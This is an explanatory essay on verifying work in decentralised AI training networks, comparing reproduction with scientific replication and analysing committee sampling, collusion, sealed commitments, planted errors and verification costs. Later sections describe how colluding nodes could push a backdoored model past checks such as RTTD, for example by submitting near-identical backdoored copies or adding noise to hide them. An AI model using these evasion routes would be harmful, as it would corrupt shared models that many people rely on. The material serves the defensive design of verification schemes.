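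The length of the test runs matters too. The agents in autoresearch@home found that a model with 12 layers did better than one with 16. The larger model had 84% more weights but completed 23% fewer training steps in the five minutes allowed. Reproducers who repeated these runs would confirm the finding, but the larger model might do better if both trained for a week.

Most networks will want to test changes on small models, because a full-sized test would take too long. Fortune reported that Karpathy recommended this approach for expensive experiments. His 20 changes carried over to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. That model was still fairly small, and the 11% is for all 20 changes together, so some of them may have done nothing. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would work at larger scale. If an important change passes on a small model, the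 network could apply it to a copy of the large model and compare the copy with the original for a while before adopting the change.

The gain from a change also depends on the rest of the code. In Prime Intellect's study, the AI model Kimi K3 removed two features that had helped it set its previous record, because a new normalisation method had made them useless. Another model, Fable 5, found pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. A third, Grok 4.5, twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own version, and a reproducer who rewrites a contributor's change from scratch could wrongly reject it for the same reason.

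Reproduction is more complicated when the network holds several code changes at once. If two contributors each propose a change that saves 50 training steps, and the reproducers test both against the same old code, both may pass. But if the changes fix the same weakness, adopting both may save little more than 50 steps. After the first is merged, the reproducers have to test the second again against the new code, and the network has to hold it until they finish.

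## How the check compares with replication in science

Scientists also repeat one another's work, and people who design decentralised networks often draw on that practice. Kim, Isozaki and colleagues (2023) call reproducibility one of the pillars of research in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus*, and propose it as a way for computers run by strangers to agree on results. In their scheme, three verifiers generate an image again from the same prompt and seed, then vote on whether the original output is right. A psychologist who repeats an experiment with new volunteers is collecting new data rather than rerunning the same computation, so science's experience with replication is a better guide to some of a network's checks than to others.

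### Same data or new data

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. A result is generalisable if it also holds in other contexts or populations. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery adopted nearly the opposite definitions of reproducibility and replicability for its journals.

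Researchers also distinguish direct from conceptual replication. A direct replication collects new data with methods as close as possible to the original ones, according to FORRT's *Direct replication*. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method.

Under the National Academies' definitions, re-running a stretch of training with the same checkpoint, data, code and seed is reproduction. Testing a claimed improvement on fresh seeds is harder to classify, because the training text stays the same but every run produces a new score, and the claim rests on those scores. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, classifies repeated studies by whether the data and the analysis are the same or different, which doesn't settle how to classify a run with a new seed. The philosopher Edouard Machery, in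 *What is a Replication?*, defines a replication as an experiment that resamples components of the original. On his account, a test on fresh seeds is a replication, and what matters is which parts of the experiment the reproducers resample.

| Check | What the reproducers change | Nearest equivalent in science |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run with the same seed | at most the machine | reproduction |
| Old and new code on fresh seeds | starting weights and batch order | direct replication |
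| Old and new code on fresh seeds and new text | the data as well | direct replication with a wider sample |
| The reproducers' own version of the change | the implementation | conceptual replication |

Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, argue that direct replications can repeat a mistake for years. In 1961 James Stoner found that people favoured riskier choices after discussing them in a group. Many psychologists confirmed this with his materials, which happened to favour risk. Moscovici and Zavalloni used a different method in 1969 and found that discussion pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leans. A similar mistake could occur in a network if every reproducer tested a code change on the benchmark its contributor had chosen.

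Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, object that many conceptual replications can't count against the original claim. If the study succeeds, researchers treat it as support, and if it fails, they blame the change of method. Nosek and Errington call a study a replication only if either outcome would change their confidence in the claim. A network that holds updates meets this standard more easily than most of science does, because its acceptance rule fixes in advance what follows from each result.

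### What the large projects found

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating about a hundred psychology studies with new data. The group called this the Reproducibility Project, though *Replication Studies* acknowledges that it should have been called the Replication Project. Nosek and Errington cite six projects in the social and behavioural sciences that together replicated 90 of 190 claims (47%).

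The newest and largest effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One of its studies, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication was large enough to have a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. But only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) fell from about 6%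 to 1%.

Some of this shrinkage occurs because luck inflated the original results, as it also inflates the results of record-setting training runs. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to come out positive if chance has exaggerated its effect.

They also applied 13 different definitions of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest required the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error. The most lenient pooled the original evidence with the new. An acceptance rule for updates could be too strict or too lenient in the same ways. The Proof of Autoresearch prototype requires the reproduced gain to be close to the claimed one, which could reject real improvements whose first measurement was inflated by luck. Pooling the contributor's runs with the reproducers' would make the opposite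 mistake of accepting false improvements, because it counts the lucky result again.

Other SCORE researchers re-ran existing analyses. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 600 papers. Author-shared data were available for only 144, though the team could obtain the underlying sources for another 38. They assessed 143 papers and reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, for example with an effect within 15% of the original. They matched about three-quarters of papers precisely when they had both the data and the code, but only about one in ten when they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources.

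Reproduction rates are higher where journals require authors to publish their data and code. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from leading journals with this requirement and could reproduce about 85% of the results. When they made reasonable changes to the analysis, such as excluding outliers, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. They caution that these journals probably do better than most.

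Many of the failures in these projects came from missing or incomplete files. A network can avoid most of these failures by refusing any update submitted without its code, settings and starting checkpoint.

### When identical numbers mislead

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. Each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. The researchers will report 80 real effects and 45 false ones. If their calculations are correct, an exact re-run will confirm all 125. A replication with new data and the same error rates will miss 16 of the real effects, but it will confirm only about two of the false ones.

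Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, found the same problem in machine learning. They distinguish three things that people may mean by reproducible:

- the original code gives the same results again (methods reproducibility),
- a new implementation gives statistically similar results (results reproducibility), or
- a different experiment supports the same conclusion (inferential reproducibility).

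In one study, researchers trained ten designs of image classifier on six datasets, using ten random seeds for each combination. Then, 1,000 times for each dataset, they picked one run of each design at random and ranked the designs by accuracy. The order changed greatly between draws on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but was steadier on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. Fixing the seed and publishing the code lets anyone regenerate a ranking exactly, but on the easier datasets another seed would often have put a different design first.

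These experiments covered only image classification, and the rankings were least stable where the designs performed about equally well. The problem is therefore worse when the gap between two methods is small relative to the noise. If new code is better by one standard deviation of the noise between seeds, a single run of each version will put the old code ahead about 24% of the time. Many gains that AI agents find in training code are about this small. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on one image dataset and complained that deep learning researchers never run as many reproductions as they need.

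Exact re-runs are still good at finding mistakes. For *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), researchers tested their training programs by running each of five seeds five times, which exposed many bugs. Brodeur and colleagues point out that re-running a study can reveal coding errors, and differences between an article and its code, that ordinary peer review would miss.

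Re-runs are less useful against scientific fraud, because invented data will produce the same table every time. They work better in a network that fixes the data, seed and starting checkpoint in advance, because a contributor can then fake only the calculation. The reproducer in such a network is more like an auditor than a second laboratory, because an ordinary weight update involves no general claim that could turn out to be false. Proposing a change to the training code does involve such a claim, and testing it on fresh seeds or with independently written code is much closer to scientific replication than an exact re-run is.

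### Who checks, who pays and who waits

Scientists usually choose what to replicate. In Brodeur's project, only 13.6% of the teams were assigned a paper. The others picked from a shortlist, and about a quarter of all teams said the time needed had influenced the choice. SCORE selected papers at random, but its replications depended on finding willing researchers with the right skills, who completed work on only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers. A network can assign reproducers at random after the contributor has committed to the work, so nobody avoids the difficult cases and a contributor can't easily arrange a friendly check.

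Choosing nodes at random also gives up expertise. Brodeur and colleagues found that teams with more coding experience reported lower robustness, probably because they were better at spotting weak results. A randomly chosen node running a standard script won't detect that the code measures the wrong thing. *Advancing Research Reproducibility in Machine Learning through Blockchain Technology* proposes a compromise in which a selected committee of researchers validates results before a shared ledger stores them. Its experiments measured the ledger's performance but didn't test whether the committee would catch errors.

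Replication in science is also hard to fund. Nosek and Errington write that funders are reluctant to pay for it, and journals to publish it, because they see it as routine work. Brodeur's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each study. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, try to reduce this labour with an AI-assisted system for re-running published analyses, which they applied to a sample of 384 political science studies. A decentralised network can pay reproducers from the same rewards as contributors, so checking doesn't depend on volunteers or special grants. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, would give most of the work of checking to whoever trains the model. Software on the trainer's side records every step and replays a random sample, and outsiders check the record. This works only if the trainer can't tamper with the part of the software that signs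 the record.

The biggest difference is whether a result can be used before it is checked. Scientists mostly publish first, and others may build on a claim for years before anyone repeats the work. The nearest equivalent to holding an update is a journal re-running the analysis before publication. Of the 62 journals that Miske and colleagues examined, two (3.2%) did this in 2018 and twelve (19.4%) did in mid-2025. Their data don't show that the check helped. They precisely reproduced 65% of the papers they tested from journals with such checks, compared with 70.5% from journals that only required authors to share data. Few journals ran checks at the time, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

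Publishing early has advantages. Bouthillier and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, a method introduced in 2015 that made deep networks easier to train. In 2018 other researchers showed that its inventors' explanation of why it worked was probably wrong, but by then the method had already helped many people. A decentralised network that waited for an explanation before adopting the method would have gone without it for those years, whereas waiting only for fresh runs to confirm the gain would have caused very little delay.

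A wrong paper is also easier to tolerate than a bad update, because researchers can ignore a paper they doubt, whereas nodes can't ignore an update once it is in the shared weights.

### What a failure means

When a replication fails, scientists argue about the reason. Tyner and colleagues warn that one failure doesn't show that the original claim was wrong. Nosek and Errington describe how Otto Loewi used frogs to show that nerves send signals with chemicals. He and others later failed to repeat the experiment. Scientists realised only much later that the effect was far harder to demonstrate in summer frogs than in the winter frogs Loewi had used.

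A network can't wait that long to accept or reject the update, and it may also have to decide whether to fine somebody. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software*, a 2025 case study, describes how researchers retrained an image-recognition system called TRUNK with the same pipeline, seed and type of GPU, but got a different tree of component networks. They had to find and adjust a sensitive parameter before they got a comparable structure. A rule that fined every mismatch would have punished them for honest work.

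A fine is reasonable if the software guarantees bit-for-bit identical results and a referee finds the step where a contributor's calculation went wrong. But if a claimed improvement disappears when the run is repeated with new random seeds, the contributor may have been lucky, so the network should reject the change without a penalty.

Networks also have to be stricter than scientists when reproducers disagree. When several teams had checked the same claim, Miske and colleagues combined their results using the rules most favourable to the original paper. That is fair when the main worry is that reproducers make mistakes, but in an open network the same rules would let a contributor pass with the help of one accomplice among the reproducers.

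### Adding variation on purpose

Supporters of networks can reply that a protocol could require the variety that science gets from having many laboratories, by giving each reproducer different seeds, test text, hardware or model sizes. Crandall and Sherman quote the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought scientists are more impressed by two replications in each of six very different settings than by twelve replications of the same experiment.

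The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the true gain from a code change varies between settings with standard deviation $\tau$, and each measurement of it has noise $\sigma$. If reproducers make $n$ measurements in each of $m$ randomly chosen settings, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.002, twelve measurements in one setting give a standard error of about 0.0021, and even a million would leave it at 0.002. Two measurements in each of six settings reduce it to 0.001 with no extra runs.

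The network still has to decide what counts as passing. If a real improvement has a 90% chance of passing in each of six settings and must pass in all of them, it will be accepted only about 53% of the time. Judging changes by their average gain avoids this but may let through a change that does harm in one setting. The right choice depends on whether the network will use the code in all six settings or only in one.

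Varying the conditions also makes cheating harder to detect in ordinary weight updates. When reproducers use different seeds or batch orders, a small harmful change can be mistaken for the normal differences between honest runs, as it was in the tests of a simplified RTTD. A network would do better to vary the conditions when it tests code changes and keep them fixed when it checks weights.

In theory, some algorithms could combine the two. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) calls an algorithm $A$ $\rho$-reproducible if

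$$\Pr[A(s_1; r) = A(s_2; r)] \ge 1 - \rho$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are separate samples of data from the same source and $r$ is a shared random seed. With a small $\rho$, two nodes could use different data and nearly always get exactly the same answer, so they could still compare hashes. The paper gives such algorithms for problems like finding an approximate median, which are far simpler than training a large neural network.

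A protocol can vary only the conditions that its designers thought to list, and nobody repeating Loewi's experiment would have listed the season. Separate laboratories differ in many ways that nobody planned, whereas nodes that run the same software share its assumptions even when their seeds and test texts differ. Asking some reproducers to write their own version of a change would add more of this unplanned variation, though bugs in those versions could cause a good change to fail the check.

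## Collusion and copying among the nodes that reproduce

Scientists who repeat a study usually work in a different laboratory from the original team, and anyone can look up who they are. In an open network, nobody can tell who owns the nodes, so a contributor may secretly run some of the reproducers or pay their owners to approve a bad update. Even the owner of an independent node may skip the work and report the answer they expect from everyone else. In both cases the reports agree but are not independent evidence.

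### The chance of drawing a friendly committee

Suppose one party controls 300 of a network's 1,000 nodes, and the network draws three nodes at random to check that party's update. The probability that the party controls all three is 300/1,000 × 299/999 × 298/998, or 2.7%. The probability that it controls at least two is 21.6%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, give the general formula for a committee with an odd number of seats. (VeriLLM is a scheme for checking the answers of language models that strangers run.) If a party controls $f$ of $n$ nodes and the committee has $k$ seats, the party gets a majority with probability

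$$P = \frac{\sum_{t=\lceil k/2 \rceil}^{k} \binom{f}{t}\binom{n-f}{k-t}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The top line counts the committees in which the party has a majority, and the bottom line counts all possible committees. For a party with 300 of 1,000 nodes, this and similar sums give:

| Seats | Party has a majority | Party has every seat | Party has at least one seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
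| 5 | 16.3% | 0.24% | 83.3% |
| 11 | 7.7% | under 0.001% | 98.1% |
| 21 | 2.5% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% |
| 51 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% |

If a committee decides by majority, enlarging it only slowly reduces the chance that a colluding party controls the vote, and the reduction is even slower when that party has more nodes. A party with 400 of the 1,000 nodes would still have a majority on a committee of 21 about 17% of the time.

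Requiring unanimity makes it much harder to push a bad update through, but it also lets any member block a good one. With three seats, the party could block a rival's honest update 65.7% of the time. A referee like Verde's, which needs only one honest member, removes most of this problem because the party would have to fill every seat to pass a bad update or block a good one.

Even 2.7% is a high risk if the party can keep trying. Over fifty attempts, the chance of getting all three seats at least once is

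$$1 - (1 - 0.027)^{50} \approx 0.74$$

With five seats it falls to about 11%.

These figures also assume that the network draws committees from all 1,000 nodes. In VeriLLM, each node registers which part of a model it holds, and the committee for that part comes only from nodes that hold it. Suppose 50 nodes qualify and one party owns 30 of them. With 3% of the network, it would have a majority on a committee of three about 65% of the time. A training network that matched reproducers to the contributor's type of GPU would have the same weakness.

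### What a random draw depends on

The calculation counts nodes, but one person can register many of them, known as Sybil identities. A party that only wants to approve its own update can send the same report from all of them, so they don't each need a separate machine. Unless each identity requires money or some other limited resource, the party can have as large a share of the network as it likes.

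Systems usually require a deposit for each identity. If 700 honest nodes have joined and the deposit is 100 coins, a party needs 300 identities and 30,000 coins to control 30% of the nodes. Wang and colleagues make nodes wait for a fixed period before withdrawing their deposits, so that open disputes can finish first. But a party that is never caught gets all its coins back, so it loses only the use of them while they are locked up.

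A network can also give out seats in proportion to deposits, so a node gains nothing by splitting its deposit among many identities. But a large deposit shows only that a node has money. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examined the Bittensor blockchain, where "miners" do machine-learning work and "validators" score it. Among miners, deposit size had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8 with rewards but almost none with a score for trustworthiness. Among validators, its correlation was 0.80 to 0.95 with rewards and 0.45 to 0.65 with how well they agreed with other validators.

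The draw also has to be unpredictable. VeriLLM's scheduler picks nodes with a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this function, but it produces a proof that lets anyone check the result. The scheduler uses the output to shuffle the eligible nodes, then gives the job to the first node and the checking to the next few. When Wang and colleagues removed this randomness in tests on ten nodes, collusion succeeded 6.4 times as often.

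A valid proof shows that the scheduler computed the function correctly, but the scheduler could still have influenced the input. In VeriLLM, the input includes a hash of the customer's request. A scheduler working with a dishonest customer could privately compute the draw for many wordings of the request and use the wording that gave them the best committee. Adding a value to the input that neither of them controls, such as the hash of a later block, would largely prevent this.

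Finally, the contributor has to commit to the update before the committee is drawn. Otherwise, the party with 300 nodes could submit honest work until its own nodes filled all three seats, which would take about 37 draws on average, and only then send the bad update, at no risk. If it must commit first, it has to submit a bad update every time, and an honest reproducer can catch it on each of the roughly 36 failed attempts, which becomes expensive when each attempt puts a deposit at stake.

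### Appealing to a larger committee

Wang and colleagues accept that a small committee will sometimes have a dishonest majority, and rely on appeals to correct it. A node whose work the committee rejects can ask once for a second, larger committee. If that committee approves the work, the members who voted against it the first time lose part of their deposits.

In their example, a node gains 6 points if its work passes and loses 2 if the committee rejects it. A failed appeal brings the total loss to 10. If the chance of winning an appeal is $q$, appealing is worthwhile when

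$$6q - 10(1-q) > -2$$

which simplifies to $q > 1/2$. As long as most of the network is honest, a node that did the work properly should therefore appeal, and a cheat shouldn't.

The second committee has to be large enough to represent the network. Ignoring rounding errors, Wang and colleagues' formula gives about 58 seats for a 99% chance of the right verdict when 70% of nodes are honest, and about 230 when 60% are. The formula is conservative, as the table above shows, but the committee does need to be much larger as the honest majority shrinks.

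Appeals mainly protect honest work from sabotage. An outvoted committee member can also ask for a second check, which helps when a dishonest majority approves bad work. But if one party holds every seat, nobody on the committee will object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their security model requires at least one honest verifier for each task, so appeals do not reduce the 2.7% in the example.

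### Why an honest-looking node may not check

A reproducer can approve a bad update without colluding with the contributor. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) describe the verifier's dilemma. Ethereum relied on miners to check each other's transactions without pay. Miners who did so fell behind in the race to add the next block, but those who skipped the check risked building on an invalid one. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the same dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015.

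Paying reproducers doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose repeating an update costs 10 coins and the network pays 12 to everyone whose report matches the majority. An honest reproducer makes 2 coins. One that approves every update without repeating it makes 12 nearly every time, because most updates are good. If the whole committee does this, the rare bad update passes unanimously.

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, try to make checking pay by letting anyone challenge a result and win the deposit behind it. They call the condition for this the falsification condition:

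$$B > \frac{F}{P_e}$$

$B$ is the deposit, $F$ is the cost of checking and $P_e$ is the probability that the result is wrong. If a check costs 10 coins, the deposit must exceed 1,000 coins when one result in a hundred is wrong, and 100,000 coins when one in ten thousand is wrong.

Shi and Joo conclude that honesty becomes the stable outcome. However, $P_e$ depends on how much challengers check. If large deposits deter nearly all cheating, challengers stop making money and leave, and cheating becomes safe again. In a simple version of this game, the share of wrong results settles near $F/B$, which is 1% for a 1,000-coin deposit. Raising the deposit lowers that share but never brings it to zero. Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may ignore results they expect to be correct, and suggest subsidising some to investigate anyway. The network would still need a way to confirm that the subsidised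 challengers had investigated.

### Sealing the answers

A network can stop reproducers from copying one another by having them submit sealed answers and open them together. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) shows why hashing the answer alone isn't enough to seal it: a node could copy another's hash, wait for that node to reveal its answer, and then reveal the same one. In BRAIN, the system the paper presents, each node hashes its answer together with a random salt and its own address. Including the address makes a copied hash useless to any other node.

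This doesn't stop a reproducer from copying the contributor. If the contributor has already published the finished weights, a reproducer can skip the training, hash those weights and submit the hash as its own result. Sealed yes-or-no votes are even weaker, because "yes" is easy to guess.

VeriLLM deals with this by requiring evidence that the verifier couldn't have copied. The model's answer is public, but its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes along the way, are not. Each verifier recomputes them and publishes the root of a Merkle tree, which commits it to all the numbers without revealing them. The scheduler waits until then to release the original node's hidden states and draw the positions to check. The verifier must reveal its numbers at those positions and prove that they belong to the tree. A smart contract compares them with the original node's numbers, allowing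 for rounding, and takes the deposit of any verifier whose numbers don't match.

As with sampled stretches of training, the random choice of which numbers to check has to come after the verifier has committed to them. A small sample is then enough. If half of a verifier's numbers are wrong, ten checks will find at least one wrong number 99.9% of the time.

Verifiers also receive their jobs in the same format as ordinary work, so that they can't take less care with one than the other. The full check takes only about 1% of the original computation, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once. Training has no such shortcut, because each step needs the weights from the previous step.

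A training network could still borrow the order of events, with the contributor publishing a commitment to its intermediate checkpoints and final weights but withholding the files. Reproducers would start from the shared checkpoint and commit to their own results before seeing the contributor's. This is easier if the network delays applying the update, because nobody needs the new weights yet. The procedure stops reproducers from copying a contributor who isn't colluding with them, but a contributor could still send the files privately to partners, who could then pass the check without doing any training.

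Copying is a practical worry on Bittensor, where a validator can save effort by repeating the scores that others have given to miners. This is called weight copying, where "weights" means scores rather than the numbers in a model. *Bittensor Protocol* suggests discouraging it by making more of a validator's reward depend on how well its scores agree with the others'. That could backfire, since a validator that copies the majority's scores agrees with them very well. Rewarding agreement works better if the scores stay hidden until any copy would be out of date. The paper's correlations don't show how many validators copy, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much difference hiding the scores would make.

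### Planting errors for reproducers to find

Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, TrueBit, gives verifiers a reason to check results by including a deliberate error in about one task in a thousand and paying a jackpot to anyone who reports it.

The node doing the task, called the solver, prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one and commits to hashes of both. The hash of the next block, combined with a secret random number the solver chose earlier, determines whether the solver must present the incorrect answer. Verifiers see only the hash of the answer presented, and they must decide whether to challenge it before the solver reveals the secret number. If the wrong answer was required, the solver then gives the customer the correct one.

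If a check costs 10 coins, a verifier working alone needs an average jackpot of at least 10,000 coins to break even. A jackpot that large attracts people who want to win it without checking. TrueBit therefore takes a deposit larger than the expected winnings from each task, so challenging everything loses money. It also cuts the jackpot sharply with each extra challenger, so a verifier gains nothing by challenging under several names.

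That second rule lets an attacker sabotage the checking. An attacker could check tasks honestly until it found a planted error, then challenge it under a hundred names and reduce the jackpot to almost nothing. If this happened often, other verifiers would leave, and the attacker could submit a bad answer with nobody checking it. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that verifiers pick tasks at random and adjust their numbers to the money available. If there are enough verifiers for six per task and the attacker controls at most a sixth of them, the chance that no honest verifier picks a particular task is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

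The solver could also weaken the check by publishing its secret number early. Everyone would then know that the task contained no planted error, and few would bother to examine it. In a later version of the rules, anyone who reports the leak receives half the solver's deposit and the network gives the task to a new solver.

Planted errors suit training best when honest runs match exactly. The error can then be any random fingerprint, and a reproducer has to repeat the training to discover that it is wrong. If the network allows a tolerance, reproducers need the actual weights to compare, so the contributor would have to produce convincing false ones. Otherwise, a reproducer could spot the fake with a quick test and collect the reward without repeating the training.

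### Making betrayal pay

Another approach is to accept that reproducers may talk to each other but try to stop them trusting each other. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) consider a customer who pays two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares the answers. They design a series of contracts and work out what a company that cares only about money would do under them.

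Say the work costs each company 10 coins and the customer pays 12. Each company also puts down a deposit of 50. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the work for 30 coins and identifies the cheat, which loses its deposit. An honest company gets its normal pay plus a bonus of 20, which is what remains of the cheat's deposit after the third party's fee.

Under this first contract, the Prisoner's contract, two honest companies make 2 coins each. If they agree to submit the same invented answer and both do so, they make 12 each. But if one breaks the agreement and does the work, it makes 22 and the other loses 50. Neither can trust the other to keep the agreement, so both do the work.

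The companies can get round this with a secret contract. The one that proposes the fraud pays the other a bribe of 5 coins, and each deposits 70 coins, which it loses if it breaks the agreement, so betrayal is no longer profitable. Dong and colleagues call this the Colluder's contract, and counter it with a third contract, the Traitor's contract, for the first company to report the fraud. That company submits the invented answer as agreed, so it keeps its secret deposit and the bribe. It also privately gives the customer the correct answer, and in return the customer covers its losses and pays it a reward.

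For the company that receives the bribe offer, the choices come out as follows:

| Contracts in force | Refuse and do the work | Join in and stay quiet | Join in and betray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | 2 | 17 | −48 |
| All three | 2 | 17 | 27 |

In the last row, the company that proposed the fraud loses 55 coins. It can foresee this, so it never makes the offer. Dong and colleagues prove that when the deposits are large enough, honesty is the only outcome in which each company does the best it can at every stage. They also ran the contracts on the Ethereum network, where each cost less than a dollar in fees.

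The proof requires the two companies to be separate, because a party that secretly owns both has nobody to betray. It also requires a task with a single correct answer and a trusted third party who can recompute it. A referee might do this in a training network whose runs are exactly repeatable, but it would be harder in one that accepts results within a tolerance.

Money from outside the network could also reward cheating. Dong and colleagues leave this out of their analysis and suggest raising the deposits above whatever the companies could gain by cheating. This is reasonable when a company is trying to save on electricity. But nobody knows what a backdoor in a widely used model would be worth to an attacker, so nobody can tell how large a deposit is enough.

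### Catching nodes that collude only when they can win

Colluding nodes can avoid suspicion by behaving honestly whenever they would lose the vote. *SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024) presents a system designed to find them without trusted computers. In the paper's simulations, each task goes to three of 20 workers. The colluders submit a shared false answer only when they hold at least two of the three places, and even then only some of the time. If six of the 20 workers collude, they get this chance on about 20% of tasks. The colluders also remember tasks they have seen and answer honestly if one is repeated.

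SERENE looks for two groups of workers that each agree internally but disagree with the other group. It sends an old task to workers that haven't seen it. If one returns an answer that differs from the earlier majority but matches another worker's, SERENE flags possible collusion, because two broken computers rarely return the same wrong answer.

SERENE then monitors the workers on further tasks until every pair has shared eight groups, and divides them into two camps according to how often they agree. To find out which camp is dishonest, it collects tasks on which members of both camps gave the same answer. The colluders must have been honest on those tasks, so the answers are probably right. SERENE sends these tasks to groups made up entirely of one camp. When colluders fill a whole group, they think they can safely lie, but SERENE already has an answer to check theirs against.

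The system detected collusion with at least 98% accuracy and needed no more than 35 tasks in half the cases. It sorted the workers with more than 80% accuracy, even when up to 90% of them were colluding. An older method by Staab and Engel, which assumes that colluders are a minority, failed completely once they outnumbered the honest workers.

These results show that an honest majority isn't always necessary, but the conditions were favourable. There was one group of colluders, the set of workers never changed, and at least two were honest. The tasks were also small, and each node generated 1,000 of them per second. If each task goes to a group of three, it takes at least 507 tasks for every pair among 20 workers to be grouped together eight times. With 1,000 workers it takes about 1.3 million, which is far too many if each task is an hour of training. In an open network, colluders could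 also abandon their identities once suspected and return with new ones.

A patient attacker would also leave less evidence. SERENE learns from repeated fraud, but one bad update may be enough to plant a backdoor. If the network required unanimity, colluders would lie only when they controlled every node reproducing an update, so SERENE would have fewer lies to learn from.

Looking for groups that agree can also lead to the opposite error, mistaking the colluders for the honest nodes. RTTD, the backdoor check by Jia and colleagues, finds the group of distances between models that are closest to one another in value and treats it as the mark of honest training. This assumes that malicious servers do not cooperate. If eight of the 16 servers instead returned near-identical copies of one backdoored model, the 28 distances between those copies would all be close to zero. Honest models differ more,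 so RTTD would take the eight colluders as its standard and reject the honest servers.

The colluders need enough members to fill the set that RTTD looks for. If the customer expects eight honest servers, seven colluders supply only 21 of its 28 pairwise distances. But if the customer expects six honest servers out of 22, the set has only 15 distances, and six of the 16 malicious servers could supply them all. Jia and colleagues relaxed the assumption in a small test with three servers, two of them honest. They sent each server several copies of the same job and still identified the malicious one, though they warn that doing this may open new weaknesses.

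The customer could refuse models that are suspiciously alike. The colluders could then make the distances between their models look like those between honest models, either by training separately with the same backdoor or by adding small random changes to their copies.

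## What reproduction costs

A larger committee is harder to corrupt, but every member who repeats the work uses about as much computation as the contributor did. If $r$ reproducers each repeat a share $h$ of the work, the total computation rises to about

$$1 + hr$$

times the original. With three reproducers, repeating everything costs 4 times as much as training alone, and repeating 5% costs 1.15 times as much. A network with a fixed number of machines pays for this in speed. In the first case only a quarter of its capacity goes into training, and in the second about 87% does.

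Software that makes results match exactly slows the contributor as well as the reproducers, so if each step takes $c$ times as long, the total becomes $c(1 + hr)$. Arun and colleagues' RepOps library took 67% longer than standard software to train a Llama model with about a billion weights on an Nvidia A100. With three reproducers repeating 5%, the total is then 1.67 × 1.15, or about 1.92 times the original. The slower arithmetic adds 67 percentage points and the checking adds another 25. A network that repeats only a small sample can therefore save more computation by accepting results that match within a tolerance than by shrinking the sample further.

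### Storage, transfers and waiting

A reproducer can start in the middle of a run only if the contributor saved a checkpoint there. For a model with a billion weights, trained with the Adam optimiser in 32-bit numbers, one checkpoint takes up 12 GB and takes 16 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, the checkpoint would take up 864 GB and the download would take 19 hours, which could be much longer than the training being checked.

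Saving checkpoints more often uses more storage but leaves less work to repeat in a dispute. In Verde, the refereeing protocol, parties who save $N$ checkpoints at each level of the search have to repeat

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

of the run. With 20 checkpoints this is 5.3%, as in the 8,000-step dispute, and Arun and colleagues estimate that the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would then need a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints it falls to 1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. Keeping Adam's state as well would triple both amounts.

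Su and colleagues calculated the storage that OVIG, their gradient-based check, would need for a run of a million steps. Saving every step would take 90.6 TiB, while saving every 2,000th would take 46.5 GiB, which is 1,996 times less. The data that each committee member downloads to check 5% of the run would shrink by the same factor, from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB. Few contributors would save every step, though, so the reduction from ordinary practice is smaller. The figures are also for a run that trains only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion weights, with an optimiser that stores no state between steps. If the contributor trained all the weights with Adam, the same number of checkpoints would take about 24 TB.

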